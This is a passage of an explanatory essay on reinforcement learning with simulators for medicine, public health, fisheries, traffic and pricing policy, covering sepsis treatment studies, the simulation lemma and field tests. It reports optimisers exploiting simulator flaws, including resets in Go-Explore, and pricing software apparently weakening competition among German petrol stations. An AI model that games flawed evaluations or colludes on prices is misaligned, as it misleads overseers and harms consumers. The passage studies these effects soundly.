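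Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to judge what doctors were reacting to. Researchers can also lose recorded information when they reduce a patient's condition to one of a few hundred states. In one experiment, Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point. The strategies learned from the later sortings agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

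### When to start vasopressin

In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, doctors usually start with a vasopressor called norepinephrine and may add another, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, a later study of a narrower question, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They used the records of 3,608 patients in California and evaluated the resulting rule on 628 others there and on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

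In the outside hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it at a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After statistical adjustment, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. If 40% of the other patients died, that would mean a death rate of about 35% for patients whose treatment agreed with the rule.

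This is better evidence than there was for the AI Clinician, because the decision is simpler and the result held across several sets of hospitals. But *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study didn't capture some important influences on survival, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics. A team that gives antibiotics promptly may also start vasopressin early, and the antibiotics may be what saves the patient.

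Researchers can calculate how strong such a hidden influence would have to be. The *E-value* is

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

where RR is the *risk ratio*, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, with the larger risk on top. When deaths are common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9. Turned over, that is 1.11, and E comes to 1.46. A hidden factor associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a factor of 1.46 each, beyond everything already adjusted for, could therefore explain the whole result. Murray and colleagues call this moderate robustness and warn that fairly small unrecorded differences could matter.

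They also question the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Over many hours, the small rewards could add up to more than the penalty for death, so a strategy might score well without saving lives. The study did not compare the rule with the simple thresholds that doctors would be most likely to use. The rule starts vasopressin in 87% of patients, so most of its apparent benefit may come from starting early in nearly everyone, which a hospital could do without RL.

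Randomised trials have not settled the question. Murray and colleagues cite pooled results with a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with both the benefit that Kalimouttou and colleagues found and no benefit. The current guideline suggests adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose between 0.25 and 0.5, a threshold that comes from expert practice, according to *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*.

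A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho tests the timing directly. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* sets two thresholds, at doses of 0.1 and 0.4. Each hospital switches between them over time, and each patient is assigned the one in use when their treatment starts. A patient's condition therefore doesn't determine the threshold, although doctors can still depart from it. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

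If patients do better with the lower threshold, this would support the general advice to start early, but it wouldn't show that the RL rule's hour-by-hour decisions are better than a fixed threshold. To show that, researchers would need to assign some patients to the rule itself, which neither the AI Clinician study nor the vasopressin study did.

### Simulators before a trial

Clinical researchers who hold this view still use simulators, often to prepare trials in which an RL algorithm makes decisions about real people. The designers usually can't change the algorithm halfway through a trial without spoiling the results, so they have to choose a good one before it starts.

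In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how they chose an algorithm for Oralytics, a study of phone messages that encourage people to brush their teeth. Twice a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a message, and its reward is the number of seconds the person then brushes. It makes only 140 decisions per participant, far fewer than most RL algorithms need.

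The team first builds a simulator that reproduces existing brushing records as closely as possible. It then makes several variants, each with a possible problem built in, such as people losing interest in the messages after a few weeks. The team runs every candidate algorithm in every variant and compares the average reward, the reward at the 25th percentile of users, and how quickly the algorithm learns. An algorithm that does reasonably well in every variant is a safer choice than one that excels in only one.

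The existing records came from people who had received no messages, so they couldn't show whether messages work, and experts supplied a range of plausible effects instead. The simulator can help the designers choose an algorithm that would learn quickly if messages help, but only the trial can show whether they do. This is close to what Jiang calls a vibe simulator, since the strategy people eventually receive comes from their own data.

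One trial can help prepare the next, as happened with HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. According to Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, the first version sent suggestions to sedentary adults at random, with fixed probabilities. The team used the results to design an RL algorithm and build simulators for testing it. The second version went to people with mildly raised blood pressure, and its algorithm had to keep learning because they might respond differently from the earlier participants.

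The designers of the second version also kept the probability of sending a suggestion strictly between 0 and 1. This probably reduced the benefit to participants, because the algorithm sometimes chose the action it had estimated to be worse. But it made the records much more useful for off-policy evaluation, because every action had some chance of occurring in every state and the researchers knew that chance exactly. With hospital records, they have to estimate it. Since the program made the choices at random, no unrecorded judgement about a participant could influence them.

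### Why trial data from a learning algorithm need special statistics

Even good trial data can mislead researchers if an algorithm was learning during the trial. In many health apps, the algorithm uses everyone's responses to decide what to send each person. If the first few participants happen to walk more after a message, later participants will get more messages. Because their treatments then depend on other people's outcomes, standard statistical methods, which assume that participants are independent, can give margins of error that are too narrow.

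Gazi and colleagues report that researchers have solved this for some simple pooling algorithms. The solution requires the probability of each action to change smoothly as the algorithm's estimates change. The correct margins of error are wider than the standard ones. Problems remain with algorithms whose choices can jump after a small change in the estimates. If such an algorithm also uses too simple a model of how people respond, as is common when data are scarce, its choices for a given person may never settle, no matter how many people take part. Two identical trials could then end with different strategies and different conclusions about whether the messages work.

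Helping participants also conflicts with learning from them. An algorithm that quickly stops using a treatment that seems poor spares participants that treatment, but leaves researchers with little evidence about whether the treatment was poor. Designers have to decide before the trial how much benefit to participants to give up for better evidence. Researchers have studied this trade-off mainly for problems where each decision stands alone, and much less for series of decisions like those in sepsis treatment.

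### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece used an RL system to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe the system in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*. Greece had far fewer tests than visitors, and it wanted to find infected people without symptoms.

Travellers filled in a form before arrival with details such as their age, sex and place of departure. The system, called Eva, grouped them into types and estimated the share of infected people in each type from recent test results. It sent most tests to the types with the highest estimates but kept some for types on which it had little data. Without those tests, it could have missed a new outbreak among travellers it had stopped testing. Eva updated its estimates with the results, and officials also used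 them to decide which countries' citizens had to show a negative test before travelling.

Bastani and colleagues estimated that Eva identified 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random allocation of the same tests would have, and between two and four times as many at the height of the season. They also estimated that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as allocations based on official statistics, such as cases and deaths in the country of departure, would have. Those statistics were poor predictors of infection among travellers, which is a strong argument for collecting data at the border.

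These figures come from modelled comparisons, not from a trial in which some airports used Eva and others tested travellers at random. They also count infected travellers found, which doesn't show how many infections were prevented in Greece. Still, the evidence comes from Eva's actual use in the place where its recommendations applied, so it is more direct than any available for the AI Clinician.

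The task was also much easier to learn and evaluate than sepsis treatment. Each traveller needed only one decision, so evaluation did not require records that matched a series of 20 decisions. Results arrived within days, and testing a traveller did not change whether they were infected.

### The limits of local evidence

Using data from one place to support advice elsewhere requires assumptions. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that a trial estimates the average effect among its own participants, and that applying it to other people requires knowledge the trial doesn't provide. They also point out that randomisation balances the groups only on average over many repetitions, so one small trial can put more of the sickest patients in one group than in the other by chance.

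If a treatment affects some patients differently from others, its average effect in one hospital may not hold in another. Suppose, for illustration, that early vasopressin prevents 10 deaths per 100 moderately ill patients and causes 5 per 100 among the most severely ill. In a hospital where 80% of patients are moderately ill, it prevents 7 deaths per 100 patients overall. In a hospital where only 20% are, it causes 2 deaths per 100 overall. Someone who didn't know that severity changed the effect would draw the wrong conclusion for the second hospital from even a perfectly run trial in the first. Deaton and Cartwright therefore want trials to be part of a wider research programme, including theory, that investigates why treatments work.

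If the second hospital insists on its own trial, it may have too few patients to get a clear answer, and it has to treat patients in the meantime. Anyone who requires data from the target therefore has to decide how similar another place must be to count as the same target, and that depends on which differences change the effect.

Some policies can't be tried out on a small scale. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole economy, and a government can't randomly assign countries to different climate policies. A tax trial with a few thousand volunteers would miss effects that appear only when everyone pays the tax, such as the fall in material prices that reduced gatherers' income in Gather-Trade-Build. The trial might measure how the volunteers changed their working hours, but not the effect on everyone else, because so few people would hardly move prices. A government could put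 the measured change in hours into a simulator, but it would still have to rely on the simulator for the effect on prices.

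## How wrong can a simulator be before its advice fails?

Every simulator contains errors, so a government that relies on one needs to know how large those errors can be before the simulator's advice fails. RL theory gives a partial answer in the *simulation lemma*, which limits how far off a simulator's evaluation of a strategy can be when its errors at each step are small. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, trace the lemma to two papers from 2002, one by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh.

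### How small errors add up

The simulator can be wrong about the rewards, and e is its largest error in the reward for any step. It can also be wrong about what happens next, and d is the largest difference between the simulated and true probabilities of any event, which statisticians call *total variation*. If the simulator puts the chance of high infections next week at 20% and the true chance is 21%, that difference is 0.01.

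Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R, and γ is the discount factor. The simulated value of any strategy then differs from its real value by at most

e / (1 − γ) + γ · d · R / (1 − γ)²

To derive this, follow one strategy in the simulator and in reality from the same state, and let D be the largest gap in value from any starting state. Three things contribute to the gap:

1. The rewards for the first step differ by at most e.
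2. The chances of reaching each next state differ by at most d. A state is worth at least 0 and at most R / (1 − γ), which is a reward of R forever. Shifting a probability of d from the best state to the worst therefore changes the expected value by at most d · R / (1 − γ). This happens one step later, so it counts γ times as much.
3. Even when both runs reach the same next state, the simulator may misjudge what that state is worth. That error is at most D, and it also counts γ times as much.

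Together, these give D ≤ e + γ · d · R / (1 − γ) + γ · D. Subtracting γ · D from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the bound.

Suppose R = 1, the rewards are perfect and the transition error is 0.01. With γ = 0.95, the bound is 3.8, and no strategy can be worth more than 20. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which rules out almost nothing. An error in the rewards does much less harm because a wrong reward affects only one step, while a wrong transition can affect every step after it. If e were 0.01 and the transitions were perfect, the bounds would be 0.2 for γ = 0.95 and 1 for γ = 0.99.

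### A fishery that can collapse

The bound describes the worst case, and whether a real error comes close to it depends on what the simulator gets wrong. Suppose a ministry sets the yearly quota for a fishery, a high quota earns 1 unit a year, and γ is 0.99. In the simulator, the fish stock never collapses, so the high quota is worth 100. In reality, the stock has a 1% chance each year of collapsing permanently. The high quota is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, so an error of one percentage point in the chance of collapse doubles the estimate.

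This is the worst a transition error of 0.01 can do with these numbers. The bound of 99 is looser because it counts the loss again in later years, even though the stock can collapse only once. But if the fish came back after one empty year, the high quota would be worth about 99, and the same error would hardly matter. A ministry deciding whether to trust a simulator should therefore check first how it models irreversible losses.

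Using the lemma also requires knowing d. Parikh and colleagues point out that methods for moving strategies from simulators to real systems assume a known limit on the simulator's error. If nobody has fished at the high quota, nobody knows how wrong the simulator is about it. Rawat describes a difference in training that makes this easy to overlook. Econometricians spend much of their effort on whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. RL researchers have traditionally had "simulator omnipotence", meaning they control the process that generates their data, so their main worry is computing time. They can calculate a strategy's simulated value precisely without any estimate of d.

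### When the ranking survives

If the ministry only wants to know which quota is better, it may not need an accurate value for each one. Suppose a low quota earns 0.9 a year. The table compares the simulator with two versions of reality, each with a 1% yearly chance of permanent collapse.

| Cause of collapse | Value of high quota | Value of low quota | Better quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the simulator) | 100 | 90 | High |
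| Disease, under either quota | 50.3 | 45.2 | High |
| Overfishing, under the high quota only | 50.3 | 90 | Low |

If disease causes the collapses, the true values of both policies are about half of what the simulator predicts, but its advice is still right. If overfishing causes them, the simulator predicts the value of the low quota exactly but gives the wrong advice. Errors tend to cancel in the comparison when they affect both policies alike, but not when they affect only one.

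The second kind of error can be tiny and still reverse the ranking. With these figures, the low quota is better once the yearly risk of collapse from overfishing exceeds about 0.11%, or one collapse in roughly 900 years. Experience is little help in detecting risks this small. Even if the yearly risk were 1%, 30 years of fishing at the high quota would have a 74% chance of passing without a collapse.

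A correct ranking isn't always enough either, because when a policy costs something to introduce, the size of its effect matters as well as its direction. Suppose disease is the cause, and switching from the low quota to the high one would require a harbour extension that costs 8. The simulator predicts a gain of 10, so the ministry builds the extension. The real gain is only about 5, so the ministry would have done better to keep the low quota.

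The lemma does guarantee some rankings. If the simulator misjudges every strategy by at most B, a strategy that leads by more than 2B in the simulator is also better in reality, because at worst the simulator overrates it by B and underrates its rival by B. With γ = 0.95 and a transition error of 0.01, the lead would have to exceed 7.6 out of a possible 20. Few sensible strategies will lead each other by that much, so in practice the argument has to be about which errors the strategies share.

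### Why optimisation finds the errors

In the fishery, the high quota scores best partly because the simulator leaves out the danger of overfishing. This kind of error is typical because an RL agent looks for the strategy with the highest simulated value, and a strategy can score highly either because it is good or because the simulator overrates it.

A larger search makes this worse. Suppose every available rule is really worth 50, and the simulator's estimates are off by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. If the agent compares 10 rules, the best-looking one will seem to be worth about 58 on average. If it compares 10,000, that figure rises to about 69. The increase is entirely error, because all the rules are equally good. A real simulator's errors are correlated, so the numbers would differ, but a planner that searches billions of tax schedules has many chances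 to find one that the simulator gets badly wrong.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a paper on agents that learn their own simulators, argues that strong optimisers inevitably exploit even minor inaccuracies. It therefore proposes to stop judging simulators by how well they predict on average, and to train them in a contest where one side adjusts the simulator and the other looks for strategies that exploit its mistakes. This is a sensible aim for policy simulators too. Trott and colleagues checked the pandemic simulator against the restrictions that states actually used, which provides little evidence of its accuracy for the rules an optimiser would choose.

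Sometimes the best strategy in a simulator can't be carried out in the real world. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) calls a strategy *unrealizable* if it depends on a combination of state and action that no strategy could reach in the real world. The paper proves that this can happen with a five-state example. The shortest simulated route to the goal passes through a state from which recovery is impossible in reality, so the strategy that scores best in the simulator fails completely in the real world.

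An agent can also exploit features of the simulator software. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Jiang discusses Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by resetting the game to positions it had already reached. Some researchers called this cheating. Jiang thinks it depends on the simulator's purpose. Resets are legitimate in a digital twin, where the learned strategy will be used directly, but not when the algorithm is meant to learn in the real system. A central bank, for example, cannot reset the economy to try a different interest rate. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, likewise ask researchers to distinguish between solving a simulator and using it as a stand-in for learning after deployment.

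### Errors that experiments can and cannot find

Parikh and colleagues, most of whom work in Amazon's supply-chain group, show why continually updating a simulator with new records from the real system may not be enough to correct its errors. If a shop orders the same quantity every week and always sells out, its records don't show whether a larger order would also have sold, so the shop can update its simulator every night without learning that demand has doubled.

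Parikh and colleagues use a deliberately simple example to prove how large the loss can become. There are two actions, and the simulator correctly rates the first as better at the start. Each time the operator takes the first action, the second becomes more valuable by a fixed amount, while the result of the first never changes. The records therefore look exactly as the simulator predicted, and the operator never switches. If the second action starts 10 units behind and improves by 1 unit per period, the operator loses at least 420 units by period 50 and 2,070 by period 100, compared with switching at the best time. The loss grows with the square of the time because the operator misses out on a larger advantage each period.

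The operator can find this error by trying the neglected action at random on a few shops for a fixed time and comparing the results. However, the test causes a loss even if it finds nothing. Suppose the neglected action loses at least 100 units each time it is tried if the simulator is still right, and the operator wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Parikh and colleagues' theorem then implies an expected loss of at least 75 units when nothing has changed.

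Such a test can't detect some other errors. Parikh and colleagues prove that no analysis of the data can detect a change that affects only state-action combinations that never occur, even during the experiment. In the fishery, a one-year trial of the high quota would show how much the boats could catch from today's healthy stock, but not how the stock would breed at a tenth of its present size, because one year of fishing would not reduce it that far. If the danger arises when the stock is that small, the trial could go well and the policy could still destroy the fishery. Off-policy evaluation has the same limitation because it can only reweight existing records.

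Data from current practice can still help predict the results of untried actions if the same cause affects the results of both. If the operator knows how strong and weak demand would each affect the results of every order size, the results of the usual orders may be enough to estimate how common strong demand has become. The operator can then calculate which new order would be best without trying it. But this depends on the operator being right about how demand affects sales, which the usual orders alone can't confirm for larger orders.

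Parikh and colleagues also compared these approaches in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. When stocking mistakes were cheap, new data hardly helped. When mistakes were expensive and demand had risen across the fleet but ordinary sales did not show it, small experiments typically raised profits by 72% over the original strategy, compared with 51% for updating from ordinary sales. When demand had not changed, the experiments reduced profits by about 2%, while two methods that let every machine explore at any time reduced them by 16–30% and 87–96%. The simulator helped decide whether to run a test and estimate what it might cost, but it was no better than chance at choosing which test to run.

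The "real" vending machines in this comparison were also a program, with a few demand levels that the researchers defined. The percentages depend on these choices, but the proofs about what can be learned from data do not.

### What has to be the same in both places

A simulator fitted to one place and used in another is sure to be wrong about something. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of *transportability* to work out which differences matter. An analyst draws a diagram in which arrows show what causes what, and marks each variable that may arise differently in the two places. The analyst then uses the theory to determine whether the effect in the new place can be calculated from the effect measured in the original place and the data available from the new one.

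The easiest difference to correct is in the mix of people. Suppose restrictions in one town prevent 40 infections per 1,000 people who work locally and 10 per 1,000 commuters. For a second town, the formula is

effect in the second town = Σ (effect in group z in the first town) × (share of group z in the second town)

Suppose restrictions in the first town prevent 40 infections per 1,000 non-commuters and 10 per 1,000 commuters. If 10% of people there commute, restrictions prevent 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37 infections per 1,000 people. If half of the second town's residents commute, the estimate for that town is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25. To make this estimate, the health office needs only a survey of commuting, but it must assume that restrictions work equally well within each group in both towns.

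The office can sometimes also correct for a difference in how people respond. For example, residents of the second town may comply less, so restrictions reduce their contacts less. If contacts spread infection in the same way in both towns, the office can measure how much past restrictions reduced contacts in the second town and use the relation between contacts and infections from the first. This works only if nothing else that affected contacts, such as a school holiday, tended to coincide with those restrictions.

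But if a more infectious variant is circulating in the second town, each contact there is more likely to cause an infection. The relation between contacts and infections that the office wanted to reuse is then different, and no survey of commuting or contacts can correct for that. The office needs data on infections from the second town, or independent knowledge of the variant. The diagram makes such assumptions visible but can't show that they are true. The Lucas critique, for example, is a reason to doubt any arrow that assumes people will respond to a new rule as they did to the old one.

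A simulator can make the correction harder than it would be with the original data. Parikh and colleagues note that transportability theory usually starts from a sample that records the important characteristic. A simulator may have averaged over that characteristic. If its designers fitted it to the first town's total infections without recording who commuted, the simulator contains only the figure of 37, and nobody can separate that into 40 and 10.

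California's class-size programme shows what can go wrong when officials overlook a condition that a policy needed to succeed elsewhere. A randomised trial in Tennessee had found that smaller classes improved several educational outcomes. California passed a law in spring 1996 and had reduced class sizes widely by autumn. Outcomes generally didn't improve, and some got worse. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Will Your Policy Work?*, explains that Tennessee had enough good teachers and classrooms, whereas California suddenly needed 18,400 more teachers and hired many who were poorly qualified. Its schools also made classrooms out of rooms they had used for other activities that helped children learn.

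Cartwright argues that California needed a causal model of its own programme more than it needed another experiment. The model would have listed what smaller classes need in order to work, and officials could have checked whether California had it. The argument is persuasive here because even a trial inside California might have missed the shortage of good teachers. A few dozen schools could probably have found enough of them, and the shortage appeared only when the whole state was hiring at once. But a model can include only the conditions that someone has thought of, and an experiment can reveal that a different one is missing.

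### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

An experiment near Nashville, Tennessee, tested driving strategies from a simulator on a busy public motorway. Heavy traffic often forms stop-and-go waves without any accident or bottleneck, because drivers overreact slightly when the car in front slows down. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave, saving fuel for itself and the cars behind. The researchers, a group called CIRCLES, wanted to know whether a few automated cars could do this for everyone on the road. Before the test, Vanderbilt University's project description, *CIRCLES*, suggested that reducing the waves could cut energy use by 10% or more.

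Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the RL part of the project. They trained two kinds of strategy, one that set a car's acceleration directly and one that worked through its adaptive cruise control. Neither could steer. In the training simulator, a lead car replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24, and behind it came one automated car and 24 simulated human drivers, all in a single lane. The human drivers followed a standard formula:

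acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)² ]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s is the gap to the car in front, and s* is the gap the driver wants, which is larger when the car is closing on the one ahead. The constants a and δ control how strongly the driver accelerates. When the gap is smaller than the driver wants, the last term exceeds 1 and the driver brakes. Jang and colleagues chose the constants so that realistic waves would form, and added random noise to trigger them.

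The automated cars also had realistically limited information. A central server suggested speeds based on traffic further ahead, but its data were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes for stretches of 500 to 800 metres. A strategy that needed perfect information would have been useless on the road. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an RL controller developed for this road and reports notable fuel savings despite the limited information, even when few of the cars were automated.

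The simulator was probably most reliable about how cars follow one another, which researchers had studied for years. It was weaker on how people would react to the automated cars. It simulated a single lane, so it could only crudely represent drivers moving in from other lanes when a car leaves a gap. The recorded speeds came from traffic without these strategies, so they contained no evidence about those reactions. In Parikh and colleagues' terms, the road test was an experiment with an action that never occurs in ordinary traffic.

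The test took place in November 2022 with 100 automated cars. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the organisers trained more than 150 drivers and sent them round two fixed routes. The motorway was unusually well equipped for measuring traffic, with 276 cameras along 4.2 miles, according to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), which describes another RL system on the same road. Software traced each vehicle's path from the video, so the researchers could study the surrounding traffic as well as their own cars.

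The early results were in the direction the simulations had predicted. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports a "trend" towards lower energy use near the automated cars, and less variation in speed and acceleration. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but it doesn't establish how much energy the cars saved or whether the project reached its 10% target. Cameras record movement, not fuel, so the energy figures also depend on a model of how much fuel each movement uses. Differences between traffic near the automated cars and traffic elsewhere may also have other causes, such as how crowded each stretch of road was. A later Vanderbilt University summary, also titled *CIRCLES*, goes further, stating that the experiment demonstrated that about 5% of cars can smooth the waves.

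It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to reinforcement learning. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* explains that the cars ran various control algorithms. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a separate motorway test of a single car with a hand-designed controller. Speeds varied half as much over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car as in front of it, although the waves began to reappear after about 600 metres. A transport ministry might therefore get much of the benefit from a simpler rule that engineers can inspect line by line.

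A test in a single month can't show all the effects of requiring such controllers in every new car. If the motorway became smoother, more people might choose to drive on it, and the extra traffic could use up some of the fuel that the controllers saved. The training simulator couldn't predict this because it took the amount of traffic as given and didn't model people's decisions about whether to drive.

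## Do simulated agents stand in for real people and firms?

Unlike the motorway simulator, which left out people's decisions about whether to drive, the tax and pricing experiments simulate little besides the decisions of people and firms. Their value as advice therefore depends on whether real people and firms would choose as the agents do.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The closest look at real firms comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority as they make it. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how adopting it affected the stations' margins (the difference between retail and wholesale prices).

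No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four measures of each station's pricing: how often the price changed each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

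Confounding is a risk here, as it is with hospital records. For example, a station may buy the software because a nearby supermarket has started selling cheap petrol, which also lowers the station's margin. Assad and colleagues therefore used an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether a station adopts the software but should not otherwise affect its margin. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted it, as a sign that headquarters was supporting the software. Headquarters is unlikely to support it because of one station's new competitor. The method would fail, however, if the same brands also told their stations to raise prices at about the same time.

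With this instrument, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station had adopted, and they were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Software that only forecast demand better should have helped stations without competitors too, so this pattern is good evidence that adoption weakened competition.

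The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. In a working paper with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three habits to class about 30% of stations as adopters, and put the increase in margins in two-station markets at about 38%. An earlier draft put it at 28%. In both versions, margins in these markets rose only when both stations adopted.

### What the petrol data can't show

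Nobody outside the industry knows which program each station used, or whether it kept learning. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier whose software many German stations adopted. Based on the vendors' descriptions, Clark and Ershov expect many such programs to use reinforcement learning. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, describes neural networks for petrol pricing that rely on fixed data sets and don't learn by trying prices in the market.

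Several mechanisms could therefore have raised the margins. If competing stations bought from one vendor, its software might have coordinated them, making the vendor the hub of a cartel. Even simple software could have raised margins without collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* models sellers whose programs react to rivals' prices and shows that such programs can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium.

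The stations' behaviour gives some support for learned punishment. Once every station in a market had adopted, a station was more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Part of this finding may follow from the method, since fast reactions to competitors were one of the signs used to identify adoption. The difference between cuts and rises is harder to explain this way. The stations also differed from the Q-learning programs in the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which usually lowered their prices after a rival's rise as well as after a cut.

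According to the 2021 working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software. The researchers take the delay as a sign of learning. But a station that changes its price ten times a day makes only 3,650 pricing decisions in a year, while the simulated Q-learning programs needed at least 400,000 periods to settle. If the stations' software was learning, it either learned much faster than those programs or had been trained elsewhere. The delay may also have occurred because managers took a year to trust the software with their prices.

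### People against a Q-learning program

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows which program each seller uses. Werner had people and Q-learning programs compete in the same market, in groups of two or three sellers. Each seller picked a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit at the lowest price if that price was no more than 4, and sellers tied at the lowest price shared the customers equally. Production cost nothing. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4.

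Werner first trained programs against each other in ten million simulated markets of each size. For the games against people, he picked a program that earned high profits, was hard to exploit and could return to high prices after a price cut, then switched off its learning. It had learned win-stay, lose-shift, one of the punishing strategies that den Boer and colleagues found in their two-price market. The program charged 4 if every seller had charged 4 or every seller had charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise it charged 1.

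The 313 participants played online in May and June 2021. They played three games with different opponents, lasting 25, 17 and 11 rounds. They knew which sellers were programs but not how those programs worked. The table gives average prices over the three games or, for markets without people, over 1,000 simulations.

| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
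| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

In the two-seller markets, the results match the German pattern. Replacing one person with a program made no statistically significant difference to prices, which rose sharply only when both sellers were programs. The match is weaker with three sellers. Partial adoption left German margins unchanged, but a single program seems to have lowered the price in the three-seller markets, although the evidence is only marginally significant. Werner attributes the lower price to the two people failing to coordinate with the program at the same time.

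The programs were poor substitutes for people. Pairs of people raised their average price from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third, far below the 3.97 that pairs of programs reached. Groups of three people went from 1.57 to 2.40, which was not significantly different from the price among three programs. A researcher who had tested only beginners would have concluded that programs collude better in both kinds of market. Adding a third seller lowered the average price by 0.44 among people in their last game and by 1.72 among programs. A competition authority relying on the simulation would have predicted the direction of the change correctly but overestimated its size about fourfold.

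Participants also found a weakness in the program. After a round in which everyone charged 1, it always went back to 4, so a person could charge 3, win all 60 customers and earn 180. In the next round the program and the person both charged 1, and the cycle began again. Against one program, the person earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, compared with 120 for charging 4 every time. Against two programs, the person earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, compared with 80. The exploit is therefore profitable only against two programs. Werner estimates that 29% of participants used it in each market, which means many of those facing one program gave up profit to undercut it.

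Werner's training results offer some support for learned punishment, because in 81% of the two-seller simulations the programs' strategies made price cuts unprofitable. With six prices, each program's table has only 36 states instead of 225. Werner also reduced exploration so slowly that a program still picked about 37% of its prices at random after 100 million periods. More practice on a smaller table may explain much of the difference from the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. A firm couldn't get that much practice from real customers, so it would have to train the program in a simulator, as Werner assumes.

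### Trying a designed rule on people

Experimenters can test a rule designed with simulated agents by having people play the same kind of game under it. Zheng, Trott and colleagues did this in the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, with players recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. With these players, the planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez formula on the trade-off between equality and productivity, and better on a welfare measure that gave more weight to the poor.

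This is a respectable result for a tax rule that had never been used on people, but the 16% advantage from the simulation did not transfer to them. Even a similar score wouldn't have shown that people behaved like the agents, because very different choices can lead to the same equality and output.

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made their simulated players resemble people from the start. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an investment game in which each player starts with some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows, and a rule divides it among the players. The researchers recorded people playing the game, trained neural networks to imitate them, and used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. New groups of people then played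 under both the learned rule and one designed by humans, and the majority voted for the learned rule. That rule partly made up for unequal starting amounts and gave little to players who contributed only a small share of their money.

Koster and colleagues extended the method in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025). Players received resources from a shared pool, which could run out, and chose how much to return. An agent trained on imitations of human players learned to be more generous when the pool was full and to give less for a while to people who kept too much. Real players earned more under its rule than under the standard ones. The researchers then worked out a simpler rule that people could understand. It did about as well and was more popular.

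These tests are stronger evidence for a design than the tax trial is, because the gains appeared among new people. The imitations also don't rely on the assumption that people maximise their own payoff. But the Lucas critique applies to the imitations, because they were trained on people's behaviour under earlier rules. The trial with new players resolves this problem within the game, though those players still couldn't hire an accountant or campaign against the rule.

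### Language models as sellers

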